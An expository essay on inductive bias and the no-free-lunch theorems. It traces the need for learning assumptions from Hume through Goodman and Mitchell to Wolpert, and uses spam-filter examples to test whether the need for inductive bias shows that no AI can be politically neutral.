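# Inductive bias, no-free-lunch theorems and the claim that no learning system can be unbiased

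## The argument and the meanings of "bias"

In machine learning, where programs derive rules from examples, inductive bias is whatever leads a program to one rule rather than another when both fit the examples equally well. A program needs such a bias because many rules agree on every case seen so far but disagree about the next one. Philosophers call this underdetermination and trace the worry behind it to David Hume. In the 1990s researchers made this worry precise with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method does well, or better than its rivals, across all logically possible situations.

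Some writers draw large conclusions from this technical fact. If every learning system needs a bias, they reason, then talk of neutral or objective AI must be mistaken. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Every system that learns from examples needs an inductive bias.
2. So no learning system is unbiased.
3. So no AI has a view from nowhere, which is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for a conception of the world that depends on no particular standpoint.
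4. So no AI is morally or politically neutral.
5. So, in some versions, all AI systems are equally biased.

A person can accept the first step and reject any later one, but published discussions often run the steps together. Simon Prince writes in his textbook *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) that "the use of inductive inference implies that machine learning models are deeply value-laden". The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a preprint of December 2025, quotes the line as a sign that a contested philosophical lesson has already reached the textbooks. A choice is value-laden when moral, social, political or practical considerations supply some of the reasons for it. Prince's sentence therefore goes from something close to step 1 to something close to step 4 without stating the steps between. The chapter it comes from, which also circulated separately as *Deep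 Learning and Ethics* (2023), reaches the conclusion through inductive risk, the chance of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one. That is a different argument from the bare need for assumptions, but a reader couldn't tell this from the sentence alone.

Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, starts from the same point but makes a weaker claim. Ratti argues that a learning system relies on the world not changing drastically, and needs further "canons" to narrow down the hypotheses that this leaves open. Ratti concludes that such systems *can* be value-laden in unexpected ways.

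Some writers also defend step 4 without relying on steps 1 to 3. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues mainly from philosophy and political science that every political topic forces some kind of position-taking and that inaction also favours a side. It adds a technical reason, that the data behind a model, including the human feedback used to tune it, may be skewed. This concern is about particular datasets and does not depend on the idea of inductive bias. Step 4 could therefore be true even if the five-step argument for it fails. None of these works asserts step 5, which would make it pointless to ask whether one system is more biased than another.

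### What a learner is

A learner is a procedure that takes examples and returns a rule for cases it has not seen. To build a spam filter, for example, a learner takes old e-mails labeled "spam" or "good" and returns a rule for labeling new ones. Engineers call this process training and the resulting rule a trained model. The target function is the true rule, which assigns the correct label to every possible e-mail. Learning is necessary because nobody has written this rule down. The hypothesis class is the set of rules from which the learner may choose.

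*Understanding Machine Learning*, a 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, begins with a naive spam filter that memorises every message the user has marked as spam. It classifies those messages perfectly but is close to useless, because a spammer can evade it by changing one word.

A filter that works has to go beyond the list. The programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, an essay of 2002, did it by counting words. Suppose a word occurs b times in a pile of B spam messages and g times in a pile of G good ones. Leaving aside some caps on extreme values and a cut-off for rare words, Graham's filter gives the word a spam probability of

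(b / B) / (2g / G + b / B).

It then judges a new message by its most telling words, fifteen of them in Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering*. Graham chose to look at single words and ignore their order, to use fifteen of them, and to put that 2 in front of the g; the old e-mails did not determine any of these choices.

People use "the algorithm" for both the learner and the trained model it produces, and Sterkenburg points out that the literature on values in AI shifts between the two meanings. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, adds a wider use, in which "algorithm" means a whole computer system used in a school, court or company. Inductive bias is a property of the learner, whereas complaints about unfairness usually concern the trained model or the wider system.

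### Where the assumptions come in

Some learners begin with explicit weights on the possible rules. These weights are the prior, and the learner revises them by Bayes's theorem, where H is a rule and E the examples:

p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E).

Imagine a training pile in which every spam message mentions a lottery and arrived after midnight, while no good message did either. The rule "lottery means spam" and the rule "after midnight means spam" fit this pile equally well, so p(E | H) is the same for both. Divide one equation by the other and almost everything cancels:

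p(lottery rule | E) / p(midnight rule | E) = p(lottery rule) / p(midnight rule).

If the learner initially gave the lottery rule four times the weight of the midnight rule, the ratio is still four to one at the end, and ten thousand more messages with the same coincidence would not change it. The preference for the lottery rule therefore comes entirely from the prior.

That need not make the preference arbitrary. Sterkenburg adapts a case from chemistry in which someone is confident that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic crystal form. They can then infer from data about one salt that all samples of it share a form. The inference depends on their assumption about crystals, which they have reason to hold.

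Other learners have no explicit prior but are restricted by their structure. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, use the equation y = Ax + B, in which the learner can adjust only A and B, so all its predictions lie on a straight line. Two points are enough to find the true relationship if it is a straight line, but if it is y = x², the learner will go wrong however much data it gets. In a neural network the corresponding choice is the architecture, the arrangement of units and connections that fixes which functions the network can represent. In today's very large networks, the architecture is probably only one source of inductive bias, since, as Sterkenburg notes, the procedure that adjusts the connections appears to contribute its own.

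A spam filter trained on an accountant's mail will not treat "invoice" as a sign of spam, but the same filter trained on a teenager's mail may. Bridewell and colleagues class a lopsided sample as a property of the data and inductive bias as a property of the learner, which seems right. Still, whoever trains the filter assumes that future mail will resemble the training mail, and cannot confirm this from the training mail itself.

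The last of these is the training objective, the measure of success that the learner tries to optimise. It is usually expressed as a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each error. Graham thinks any spam filter should have a "knob" that lets through more spam in exchange for losing fewer good messages. Where to set it depends on how many advertisements a person would put up with to avoid missing one job offer, which can't be determined from word counts. Stinson gives the example of YouTube, which optimised its recommendation system for engagement, such as viewing time and clicks, when it could have chosen user satisfaction or the reliability of sources.

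Whether the objective is part of the inductive bias is debatable. For most of his analysis, Sterkenburg treats the objective as part of stating the problem and inductive assumptions as entering only in solving it, though he concedes that the distinction is less clear in real systems. This matters somewhat for the five steps, because values that enter with the objective may not enter through inductive bias.

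### Four things called bias

In step 1, "bias" means inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, call this a "very limited sense" of the word, in which the learner is biased only by comparison with the full range of conclusions that the data alone would allow. For example, a learner that fits straight lines to measurements of how far a spring stretches under different weights has a very strong inductive bias. Yet its estimates are right on average within the range where the spring stretches in proportion to weight, given ordinary random errors of measurement. They are also neither unfair to anyone nor politically slanted.

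Statistical bias is the difference between an estimator's average output and the true value. An estimator is any procedure for guessing a quantity from data. In symbols, if θ is the true value and T the estimate, the bias is

E[T] − θ,

where E[T] is the average of T over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Stinson illustrates the idea with a survey of people's heights whose organisers pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a notice board. Tall people sign up, and the average comes out too high. Stinson applies the term to the gap in any single sample, so that a random sample which happened to average 210 cm in a population averaging 170 cm would count as biased. The definition in terms of repetitions is stricter, and it separates two kinds of error that the looser usage merges. Random samples miss in both directions and the misses cancel out over many surveys. With the sheet at the top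 of the board they do not cancel.

Graham deliberately gave his filter a statistical bias. He wanted to "bias the probabilities slightly to avoid false positives", which are good messages that the filter wrongly throws away. If a word appears 10 times per 1,000 messages in both spam and good mail, an even-handed estimate of its spam probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01), or one half. Graham doubles the good-mail count, which lowers the estimate to 0.01 / (0.02 + 0.01), or one third. The estimate is systematically too low, but this doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly.

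Unfair bias is systematic treatment of people or groups that departs from a moral or legal standard, and it does not require a learner. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian according to Stinson, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The sorting rule did not learn or estimate anything, so it had neither an inductive nor a statistical bias. Stinson also describes supervising a university mathematics exam in a hall for students at the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. Alphabetical order had sorted people by race just as thoroughly there, but no one was disadvantaged, because these students had the same desks, light and paper as everyone else.

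An accurate model can still be unfair. Bridewell and colleagues point out that when the only available data come from an unjust practice, the most accurate model of those data may perpetuate the injustice.

Political slant is systematic favour towards one side of a political dispute, relative to a stated standard of even treatment. Someone has to state the standard because plausible standards conflict. Suppose one party's mail reads much more like advertising than its rival's, and a spam filter scores every message by the same word counts. The filter will discard more of that party's mail. It is slanted if even treatment means that equal shares of both parties' mail get through, but not if it means that the same words get the same score. Slant can also occur without any of the other three biases. A party might put a question-and-answer program on its own website, with every reply written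 by hand and favourable to the party. That program learns nothing and estimates nothing, and a party is entitled to campaign on its own website.

Waters and Honenberger think the various uses of "bias" have something in common. Following the philosopher Thomas Kelly, they define bias as the violation of some relevant standard of symmetry, and they find such a violation both in a learner that favours one hypothesis and in an employer who favours one race. But they hold that a system can be biased in one way without being biased in another, and they ask anyone who alleges bias to specify which symmetry is broken and whether breaking it is bad. People usually present the five steps without specifying either.

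People who want the opposite conclusion rely on the same loose use of "bias". Bridewell and colleagues quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote in 2020 that machine-learning algorithms can no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b can. Bridewell and colleagues use the same equation to show that inductive bias is unavoidable. A straight line works as an example for both claims, provided that "bias" has a different meaning in each. The question for the five-step argument is whether the word keeps the same meaning from step 1 to step 5.

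## Why a learner without preferences cannot generalise, from Hume to Mitchell (1739 to 1980)

The first step of the argument, that every system that learns from examples needs an inductive bias, rests on reasoning that dates back to at least 1739. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* published that year, Hume asked what leads people from things they have observed to conclusions about things they have not. People who have often seen flame and felt heat together expect heat the next time they see a flame, before they feel any.

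### Hume's problem

Hume thought that reasoning could produce this expectation only with an extra premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The philosopher Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this premise the Uniformity Principle. She presents Hume's case as a dilemma, because Hume recognised only two kinds of argument that could support the principle.

A demonstrative argument, as in geometry, has a conclusion that nobody can deny without contradiction. The Uniformity Principle can be denied without contradiction, since anyone can imagine the course of nature changing and the next flame being cold. A probable argument reasons from experience, for example that new cases will resemble old ones because they have done so in the past. But that inference itself moves from observed cases to unobserved ones, which is the step the argument was supposed to justify.

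Hume considered whether hidden powers could justify predictions from past experience. In an example from his later work, bread has nourished people before, so perhaps it has a hidden power to nourish that will act again. Hume was willing to grant the power for the sake of argument, but asked why anyone should expect the next loaf to have it. They can perceive only that loaf's colour, smell and so on, and experience shows at most that earlier loaves had the power at the time. If someone replies that similar-looking loaves have always had similar powers, Hume can ask again why the next loaf should be the same.

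Hume accepted that people make such inferences and attributed them to custom, or habit. After enough experience of flames with heat, the mind can hardly help expecting heat when it sees a flame. Henderson reports a continuing dispute over whether Hume also meant that the inferences are unjustified, or only that reasoning doesn't produce them. The second, weaker reading is enough for step 1, because it still means that something besides observations and logic has to lead the mind to its prediction, and a computer program has only the habits its design gives it.

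One reply to Hume is to ask for less. Perhaps mathematics can show that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Henderson discusses the best-known attempt, which imagines drawing balls from an urn that holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion. If n of the first N balls are white, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next one is white as

(n + 1) / (N + 2).

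After 90 white balls in 100 draws, the formula gives 91/102, or about 0.89. This prediction depends on a prior that treats every proportion of white balls as equally likely. If a separate toss of a fair coin had instead decided the colour of each ball, the first hundred balls would carry no information about any other ball, and the chance that a new one is white would stay at one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, trace this kind of observation back at least to George Boole in 1854.

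Both priors look like reasonable ways to represent ignorance, but they give 0.89 and 0.5 from the same hundred balls. The first spreads its weight evenly over the possible proportions, and the second over the possible arrangements of colours. Treating all possibilities equally therefore still requires an assumption, because someone must first decide what to count as a possibility. Henderson suggests that the choice of prior may be exactly where empirical assumptions enter.

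Some philosophers doubt that induction needs a premise as sweeping as the Uniformity Principle. On the local view that Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up, each inference rests on specific facts about its subject, as in the earlier case of the crystals. This may well be a better account of how scientists justify their conclusions, but it is consistent with step 1, because those facts still have to come from outside the examples.

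### Goodman's "grue"

Even a person who is sure that the future will resemble the past has to decide in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain time t, say midnight tonight, and it is green, or if no one examines it before t and it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald dug up tomorrow will be green according to the first generalisation and blue according to the second.

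Emeralds would not have to change colour at midnight for all of them to be grue, though people often explain the term that way. The mathematician Timothy Chow, who has collected Goodman's exact wordings, points out that all emeralds would be grue if miners found the green ones first and the blue ones afterwards. Goodman later made the same clarification himself. He also invented "grund", which applies to green things examined up to t and to round things not so examined. Every emerald examined so far is grund, so a record of only green stones fits the prediction that emeralds examined after t will be round, even though the record doesn't include shape.

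Goodman answered the natural objection that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition mentions a time. He defined "bleen" to apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. The form of the definitions therefore doesn't show which word is artificial.

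Norton (2006), in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, replies that in ordinary circumstances facts distinguish the two descriptions. Emeralds, for instance, get their colour from traces of metals such as chromium, and a jeweller's inspection has no effect on chromium. Norton concludes that the riddle defeats only accounts of induction that cannot use such facts, like the bare instruction to extend whatever pattern the data show. This seems right, and it means people can have good reasons for preferring "green". But a program that receives only a list of emeralds with their colours and dates doesn't have the chemistry, so someone has to supply it or add a preference for "green" that has the same effect.

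Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a slightly different lesson from Goodman. Even if we were assured that induction is justified, we still wouldn't know how to carry it out, because any record of the past contains many patterns that lead to different predictions. Anyone who builds a learner faces this problem before training starts, when choosing which features of each case to record. For example, a table with a column for "green" and none for "grue" already favours one prediction about tomorrow's emeralds.

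### Mitchell's version spaces

Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) brought the problem into computer science. It treated learning as a search through a hypothesis class. The program compares each rule in the class with the examples so far and discards any that gets one wrong. The remaining rules make up the version space. If they all classify a new case the same way, the program can classify it without having to choose among them.

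Mitchell argued that a program could never generalise beyond its examples if it started with every logically possible rule, without favouring any, and used only the examples to eliminate them. It would do no better than the memorising spam filter described earlier.

For example, suppose a spam filter records three yes/no features of each message: whether it mentions a lottery, whether it arrived after midnight and whether it has an attachment. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of message. A rule labels each kind "spam" or "good", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. (Sterkenburg and Grünwald use the same set-up to classify bowls of oatmeal as tasty or not by temperature, colour and smell.) The user now labels five of the eight kinds.

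| Lottery | After midnight | Attachment | User's label | The 8 remaining rules | Best single-feature rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | spam | 8 spam, 0 good | spam |
| yes | no | yes | spam | 8 spam, 0 good | spam |
| yes | no | no | spam | 8 spam, 0 good | spam |
| no | yes | yes | good | 0 spam, 8 good | good |
| no | no | no | good | 0 spam, 8 good | good |
| yes | yes | yes | unseen | 4 spam, 4 good | spam |
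| no | yes | no | unseen | 4 spam, 4 good | good |
| no | no | yes | unseen | 4 spam, 4 good | good |

The five labels eliminate every rule that disagrees with any of them. The three unseen kinds of message can be labelled in 2³ = 8 ways, so 8 of the 256 rules remain. With S for spam and G for good, these rules label the unseen kinds, in table order, as SSS, SSG, SGS, SGG, GSS, GSG, GGS and GGG. For each unseen kind, four rules give the label spam and four give good.

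This tie does not depend on which five messages the user labeled. For every remaining rule that makes some unseen message spam, there is another that matches it on all the other messages and makes this one good. Both fit the examples, so the two sides always have equal numbers. Weighting every rule equally therefore puts the chance of spam at one half for each unseen kind. (The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s extend this sort of averaging over all possible target functions to the performance of any learner.)

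More examples don't help the filter classify the kinds of message still unlabeled. A sixth label cuts the eight rules to four, which split two against two on each of the remaining kinds. A seventh leaves two rules, which give opposite answers for the last kind. The filter can classify a message only once the user has labeled one exactly like it. Labeling every kind is only tedious with three features, but with twenty yes/no features it would take 1,048,576 labels.

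If we now allow only rules that use a single feature, there are six, because each feature gives one rule on which its presence means spam and one on which its absence does. The first two messages in the table eliminate five of them. Both messages are spam, but they differ on midnight and on the attachment, so each of the four rules based on those features gets one message wrong. Both mention a lottery, which eliminates the rule that only messages without a lottery are spam. The remaining rule is that a message is spam exactly when it mentions a lottery. It also fits the other three labels and gives a definite answer for every unseen kind of message.

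Both learners see the same five messages. The second can predict because its designer excluded 250 rules before any mail arrived, but nothing in the messages shows that the designer was right to exclude them. For a user who runs a lottery and receives its accounts overnight, the correct rule might be that lottery messages are spam unless they arrive after midnight with an attachment. That rule fits all five labels, but the single-feature learner would mark the accounts as spam.

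Examples can still be evidence against an assumption of this kind. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to label five messages, and the six single-feature rules match only six. If the labels were any of the other 26, no rule would remain, and the designer would know that the restriction was wrong or that the user had mislabeled something. With the learner that starts with all 256 rules, the designer never gets this warning, because eight rules remain whatever the labels are.

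### Weaker biases, and biases that a program finds for itself

Limiting the filter to one feature is drastic, and a milder restriction would have worked as well here. Candidate elimination, Mitchell's algorithm for searching version spaces, typically relied on the assumption that the target was a conjunction, meaning a list of required feature values. Riddle (1999), in course notes on the algorithm, attributes its ability to generalise to this assumption. With three features there are 27 such lists, because a rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. The three spam messages in the table show that the rule must ignore both midnight and the attachment. A rule that also ignored the lottery would wrongly classify the two good messages as spam, so again only the lottery rule remains.

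A learner can also keep all 256 rules and rank them. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which concerns the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which concerns how it searches among them. Suppose the filter always picks the consistent rule that uses the fewest features. It too will choose the lottery rule after these five messages. If the overnight accounts then arrive and the user marks them as good, the single-feature learner has no rules left, while this filter switches to a rule with an exception. This filter excludes no rules in advance, but its preference for fewer features is still an inductive bias because it did not come from the messages. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a far more general ranking of this kind, a prior that gives more weight to what short computer programs can produce.

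A program with a fixed language for stating rules cannot learn anything that the language cannot describe. To address this, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, proposed a framework in which a program extends its own language when necessary. This makes a poor initial bias much less damaging. But a language can be extended in many ways, and the framework relies on several sources of knowledge to identify plausible extensions. The choice of a new bias therefore depends on further assumptions, much as the reply to Hume that appealed to hidden powers needed further justification.

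### What Mitchell thought a good bias was

Mitchell thought that learning required a bias, so he asked which biases a designer could justify. He listed several sources, including factual knowledge of the domain, such as the chemistry of emeralds; a preference for simple or general rules; knowledge of where the training examples came from; and analogy with things the program had already learned.

He also included the intended use of the learned rule. If wrongly answering "yes" is much worse than wrongly answering "no", a program should prefer the narrower of two rules that fit the examples equally well. Graham's doubled count of good mail reflects the same concern. Unlike the other sources on the list, intended use concerns how bad a mistake would be for someone, and it gives no reason to think the narrower rule is more likely to be true. Mitchell's list therefore allows practical considerations,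 and potentially moral ones, to supply an inductive bias, but doesn't imply that they always do. For example, a designer who restricts a program to straight lines because springs stretch in straight lines has used only a fact about springs.

Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) tried to put Mitchell's conclusion on a firmer mathematical footing in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*. They treat learning as a search for a target set within a larger space, and prove that an algorithm with zero bias does no better than uniform random sampling. The result is less informative than it sounds, because they define bias as the algorithm's average success on the target minus the success rate of random sampling, so zero bias means equal success by definition. Their definition also differs from Mitchell's. A learner with a strong but mistaken preference has a large bias in his sense but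 a negative bias in theirs. The theorem isn't needed for Mitchell's conclusion, since the count of rules in the spam example already shows why it holds.

Step 1 is therefore sound, provided that "learns" means more than giving answers. A program with no preferences could toss a coin for each unseen message, but its answers would have nothing to do with the examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the need for inductive bias the "central insight" of machine learning. They add that this insight applies to procedures that fully specify which conclusion follows from which data, and they leave open whether everyday human reasoning is like that.

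Mitchell used "bias" as a neutral term. Even a program that uses correct chemistry to predict the colour of emeralds is biased in his sense, unlike one that can only report the colours of emeralds it has already seen. He wanted researchers to make their programs' biases as explicit as the training examples, so that they could ask what justified each bias.

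## The no-free-lunch theorems and what they assume, 1992 to 2023

Mitchell's argument shows that a learner needs some inductive bias, but not whether one bias is better than another. In the 1990s two researchers concluded that mathematics alone, without any facts about the world, cannot rank learners. Wolpert (1992), in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, proved that mathematics alone cannot justify expecting a rule that fits the training examples to do well on other cases. Anyone who expects this is therefore making an assumption about the physical universe. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, gave a similar result. If a learner does better than chance in some situations, it must do worse than chance in others, and the total gains equal the total losses.

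Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this into a comparison between learners. Loosely, for any two learners A and B, A beats B on as many target functions as B beats A, if a win means making fewer errors and each win is weighted by its size. Wolpert credited the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. In 1997 Wolpert and Bill Macready proved a counterpart for programs that search for the best of many options.

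### The counting proof

Schaffer and Wolpert both measured errors only on unseen cases, because a learner can get the training cases right by memorising them. In the simplest version, each answer is either right or wrong.

The spam example from the previous section is small enough to check the result by hand. After the user's five labels, eight of the 256 rules are left in the version space, and together they label the three unseen kinds of message in all eight possible ways. The single-feature learner follows the lottery rule, which labels the unseen kinds spam, good, good (SGG). The table compares it with a contrarian learner, which fits the same five labels but reverses the lottery rule on the unseen kinds, and with a learner that calls every unseen message good. Each entry is how many of the three unseen kinds the learner gets right.

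| True labels of the unseen kinds | Lottery rule (SGG) | Contrarian (GSS) | Always good (GGG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| SSG | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SGS | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SGG | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| GSS | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GSG | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GGS | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GGG | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every column contains one 3, three 2s, three 1s and one 0. Under uniform weighting, each learner is therefore right on half of the unseen cases on average, the same as guessing by coin flip.

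The general proof uses the earlier pairing of rules that differ on a single unseen message. The learner's label for that message is right under one rule in each pair and wrong under the other. This holds for every unseen message, set of training labels and learner, so the average error on unseen messages is always 1/2. The original theorems also cover noisy labels, where a user sometimes marks the same kind of message as spam and sometimes as good. Uniform weighting then means that each kind's chance of being marked as spam is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

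Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a version of the no-free-lunch result for predictions made over time. Each morning for three days, someone guesses whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method is right every day in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every day in the remaining one. This includes methods that nobody would call learning, such as always guessing the opposite of what happened the day before.

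Wolpert's best-known illustration concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. In "anti-cross-validation" the researcher keeps the one that makes the most errors. Each procedure takes examples and returns a rule, so each is itself a learner, and by the theorem they have the same average error. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the second procedure. But he thinks nobody has yet stated mathematically the assumption that makes the first one better.

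The result also depends on how errors are scored. Wolpert (1995) noted that if the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, some learners beat others on average, with no assumption about the target function. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1 with equal chances. A guess of 1 has an average penalty of 0.5, while a guess of 0.5 always has a penalty of 0.25. This advantage comes from hedging, which requires no training examples.

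### Bias towards one target is bias against the rest

Montañez and colleagues prove a similar balance for their measure of bias, which is an algorithm's success on a target, averaged over the data or feedback that might guide the search, minus that of random sampling. Suppose there are four candidate rules, one of which is the target, so random sampling succeeds a quarter of the time. An algorithm picks rule 1 with an average probability of 0.7 and each of the others with 0.1. Its bias is 0.7 − 0.25 = +0.45 if the target is rule 1, and 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 if the target is any other rule. The biases for the four possible targets add up to zero.

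Montañez and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm and every source of data, the biases towards all targets of a given size sum to zero. For single-item targets, this is because the algorithm's probabilities of picking each item sum to 1, as do those of random sampling, so the differences between them sum to zero. An algorithm can therefore favour a target only at the expense of others. Montañez and colleagues also show that it can strongly favour only a few targets. For example, in a space of a million items, an algorithm can have a bias of 0.1 or more towards at most nine single-item targets.

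The theorem doesn't imply that a learner that is good at one task must be bad at another, because the sum keeps the source of data fixed while the target changes. In ordinary learning, a different target function produces different labels, and the learner can learn from them. The single-feature spam filter would learn "attachment means spam" just as easily as the lottery rule if the user's labels fitted it. Montañez and colleagues attribute all successful machine learning to this dependence between the target and the data. Their result limits what an algorithm can do when the data contain no information about the target.

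### What uniform weighting assumes

*For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (Rao and colleagues, 1995) accepts that Schaffer's law is true but objects that it sums performance over all target functions regardless of how probable each one is. It concludes that such a sum is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, likewise attributes the result to treating all probability distributions as equally likely.

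In the spam example, giving equal weight to all 256 rules has the same effect as the coin tosses in the urn example. The user's label for one kind of message is no evidence about any other kind. Uniform weighting therefore assumes that the examples a learner has seen have no bearing on those it hasn't. This assumption is not neutral, and it directly implies that every learner fails.

A different set of weights gives a very different result. Suppose we give half the total weight to the six single-feature rules, in equal shares, and spread the other half evenly over all 256 rules. The lottery rule starts with an extra weight of 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The user's five labels then eliminate the other five single-feature rules. They also leave 8 of the 256 rules in the evenly spread half, with a combined weight of 1/2 × 8/256 = 1/64. By Bayes's theorem, the share that belongs to the lottery rule's extra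 weight is now

(1/12) / (1/12 + 1/64) = 16/19.

The lottery rule is right on all unseen cases with probability 16/19 and on half of them with probability 3/19. A learner that follows it is therefore right, on average, on 16/19 + (1/2 × 3/19) = 35/38 of unseen cases, or about 92%. The contrarian learner fits the same five labels but is right on only about 8% on average. Both learners have an inductive bias, and under uniform weighting they would be equally accurate on unseen cases.

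With more examples, a much smaller departure from uniform weighting is enough. Suppose messages have twenty yes/no features, which gives 40 single-feature rules. These rules share 1% of the weight, and the other 99% is spread evenly over every logically possible rule. If the user labels 30 different kinds of message and only one single-feature rule fits them all, that rule's extra weight is 0.01/40 = 0.00025. The evenly spread weight that still fits the labels is 0.99/2³⁰, which is less than one part in a billion. The odds in favour of the single-feature rule are therefore about 270,000 to 1. A learner that gives 99% of its weight to a world without patterns would still learn quickly, provided that the remaining 1% is on a small set of rules that includes the right one.

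That proviso matters because non-uniform weighting can also favour learners that seem perverse. Suppose the smaller example's user regards exactly four of the eight kinds of message as spam, and the filter has seen seven of the eight. The remaining kind must belong to the label with only three kinds so far, so a learner that predicts the rarer label will always be right about it, while one that predicts the more common label will always be wrong.

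*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) goes further than Rao and colleagues and calls the assumption behind the theorems "misguided" and seemingly "absurd" in any real situation. Probably nobody thinks the assumption holds in real situations. But this doesn't answer Hume, who could ask what justifies our confidence that the world has patterns, and that they are the kind our learners look for.

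### Wolpert's restatement

Wolpert thinks the objection misses the point of his theorems. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021, published in a philosophy journal in 2023), he denies that they assume a uniform universe, or that uniform weighting is the best way to represent ignorance. He describes the uniform average as a mathematical tool for comparing learners.

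His 2020 chapter shows what the tool is for. In simplified form, a learner's expected score is a sum over all target functions f:

expected score = Σ (score on f) × (weight of f).

The scores depend only on the learner, and the weights depend only on the world. In the table above, a weight of 1/8 on each row gives every learner an average score of 1.5. Putting all the weight on row SGG gives the three learners 3, 0 and 2. A learner does well when it scores high on the rows with the most weight, which Wolpert calls being "aligned" with the world, but a learner's design alone cannot ensure this alignment.

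Wolpert's main reply to critics who say the real weights are non-uniform is that they have to say which non-uniform weights are right, and why. To support this, he proves a further theorem, which averages over all possible priors. If learner A beats learner B under some priors, it loses to B by a corresponding amount under the rest.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the problem at the level of priors, because counting all priors equally is also a uniform weighting. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, makes the point with a calculation. If every chance p of an event is equally likely, the expected chance is ∫p dp from 0 to 1, which is one half, the same as for a fair coin.

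They also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In 1996 Wolpert argued that anyone who uses a learner must show that the true prior is one under which that learner does better than chance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has to justify the uniform weighting behind his claim that all learners are equal. They even doubt that it makes sense to speak of the probability of a whole learning situation, as though some physical process assigned target functions to the universe.

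Part of this dispute arises because Wolpert has made claims of different strength. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that in 1992 he argued only that a patternless universe cannot be ruled out in advance, so pure reasoning cannot establish how to generalise. The later slogan that all learners are equivalent on average is stronger. The 1992 claim seems right to me, but only in the sense in which Hume was right. It needs no uniform weighting, because a single possible universe without patterns is enough to prove it. But it doesn't show that the learners people use are equally good. The theorem about priors would show this only if every prior deserved equal weight.

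*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) grants that the theorems lose their force under reasonable assumptions about the target function, but argues that, more generally, any procedure for deciding whether one's assumptions are adequate has assumptions of its own. This regress supports step 1 of the five-step argument, but it has no bearing on whether one set of assumptions is better than another.

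### A theorem that needs no weighting

A different no-free-lunch theorem avoids the dispute about weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss the version in the 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. In that version, every learner whose training sample contains at most half as many examples as there are possible cases has an expected error of at least 1/4 in some situation where another learner has no error. The error is measured over all cases, including any that appeared in training.

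To see where the 1/4 comes from, suppose that all eight kinds of message are equally common and the user labels four messages. At least four kinds remain unseen, and these make up at least half of the mail. Averaged over all 256 rules, any filter gets half of the unseen kinds wrong, so its average error over all mail is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For at least one rule, the filter's error must be at least as high as this average. The filter does badly for a user whose labels follow that rule, but a program that ignores the examples and always returns that rule makes no mistakes for the same user.

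The proof uses a uniform average only to show that a bad case exists, so it doesn't assume that the 256 rules are equally probable. This fits Wolpert's description of the average as a tool well. The conclusion is correspondingly weaker. Every learner fails in some situations, but the theorem doesn't establish how often those situations occur in practice, and one learner's failures may matter much more than another's.

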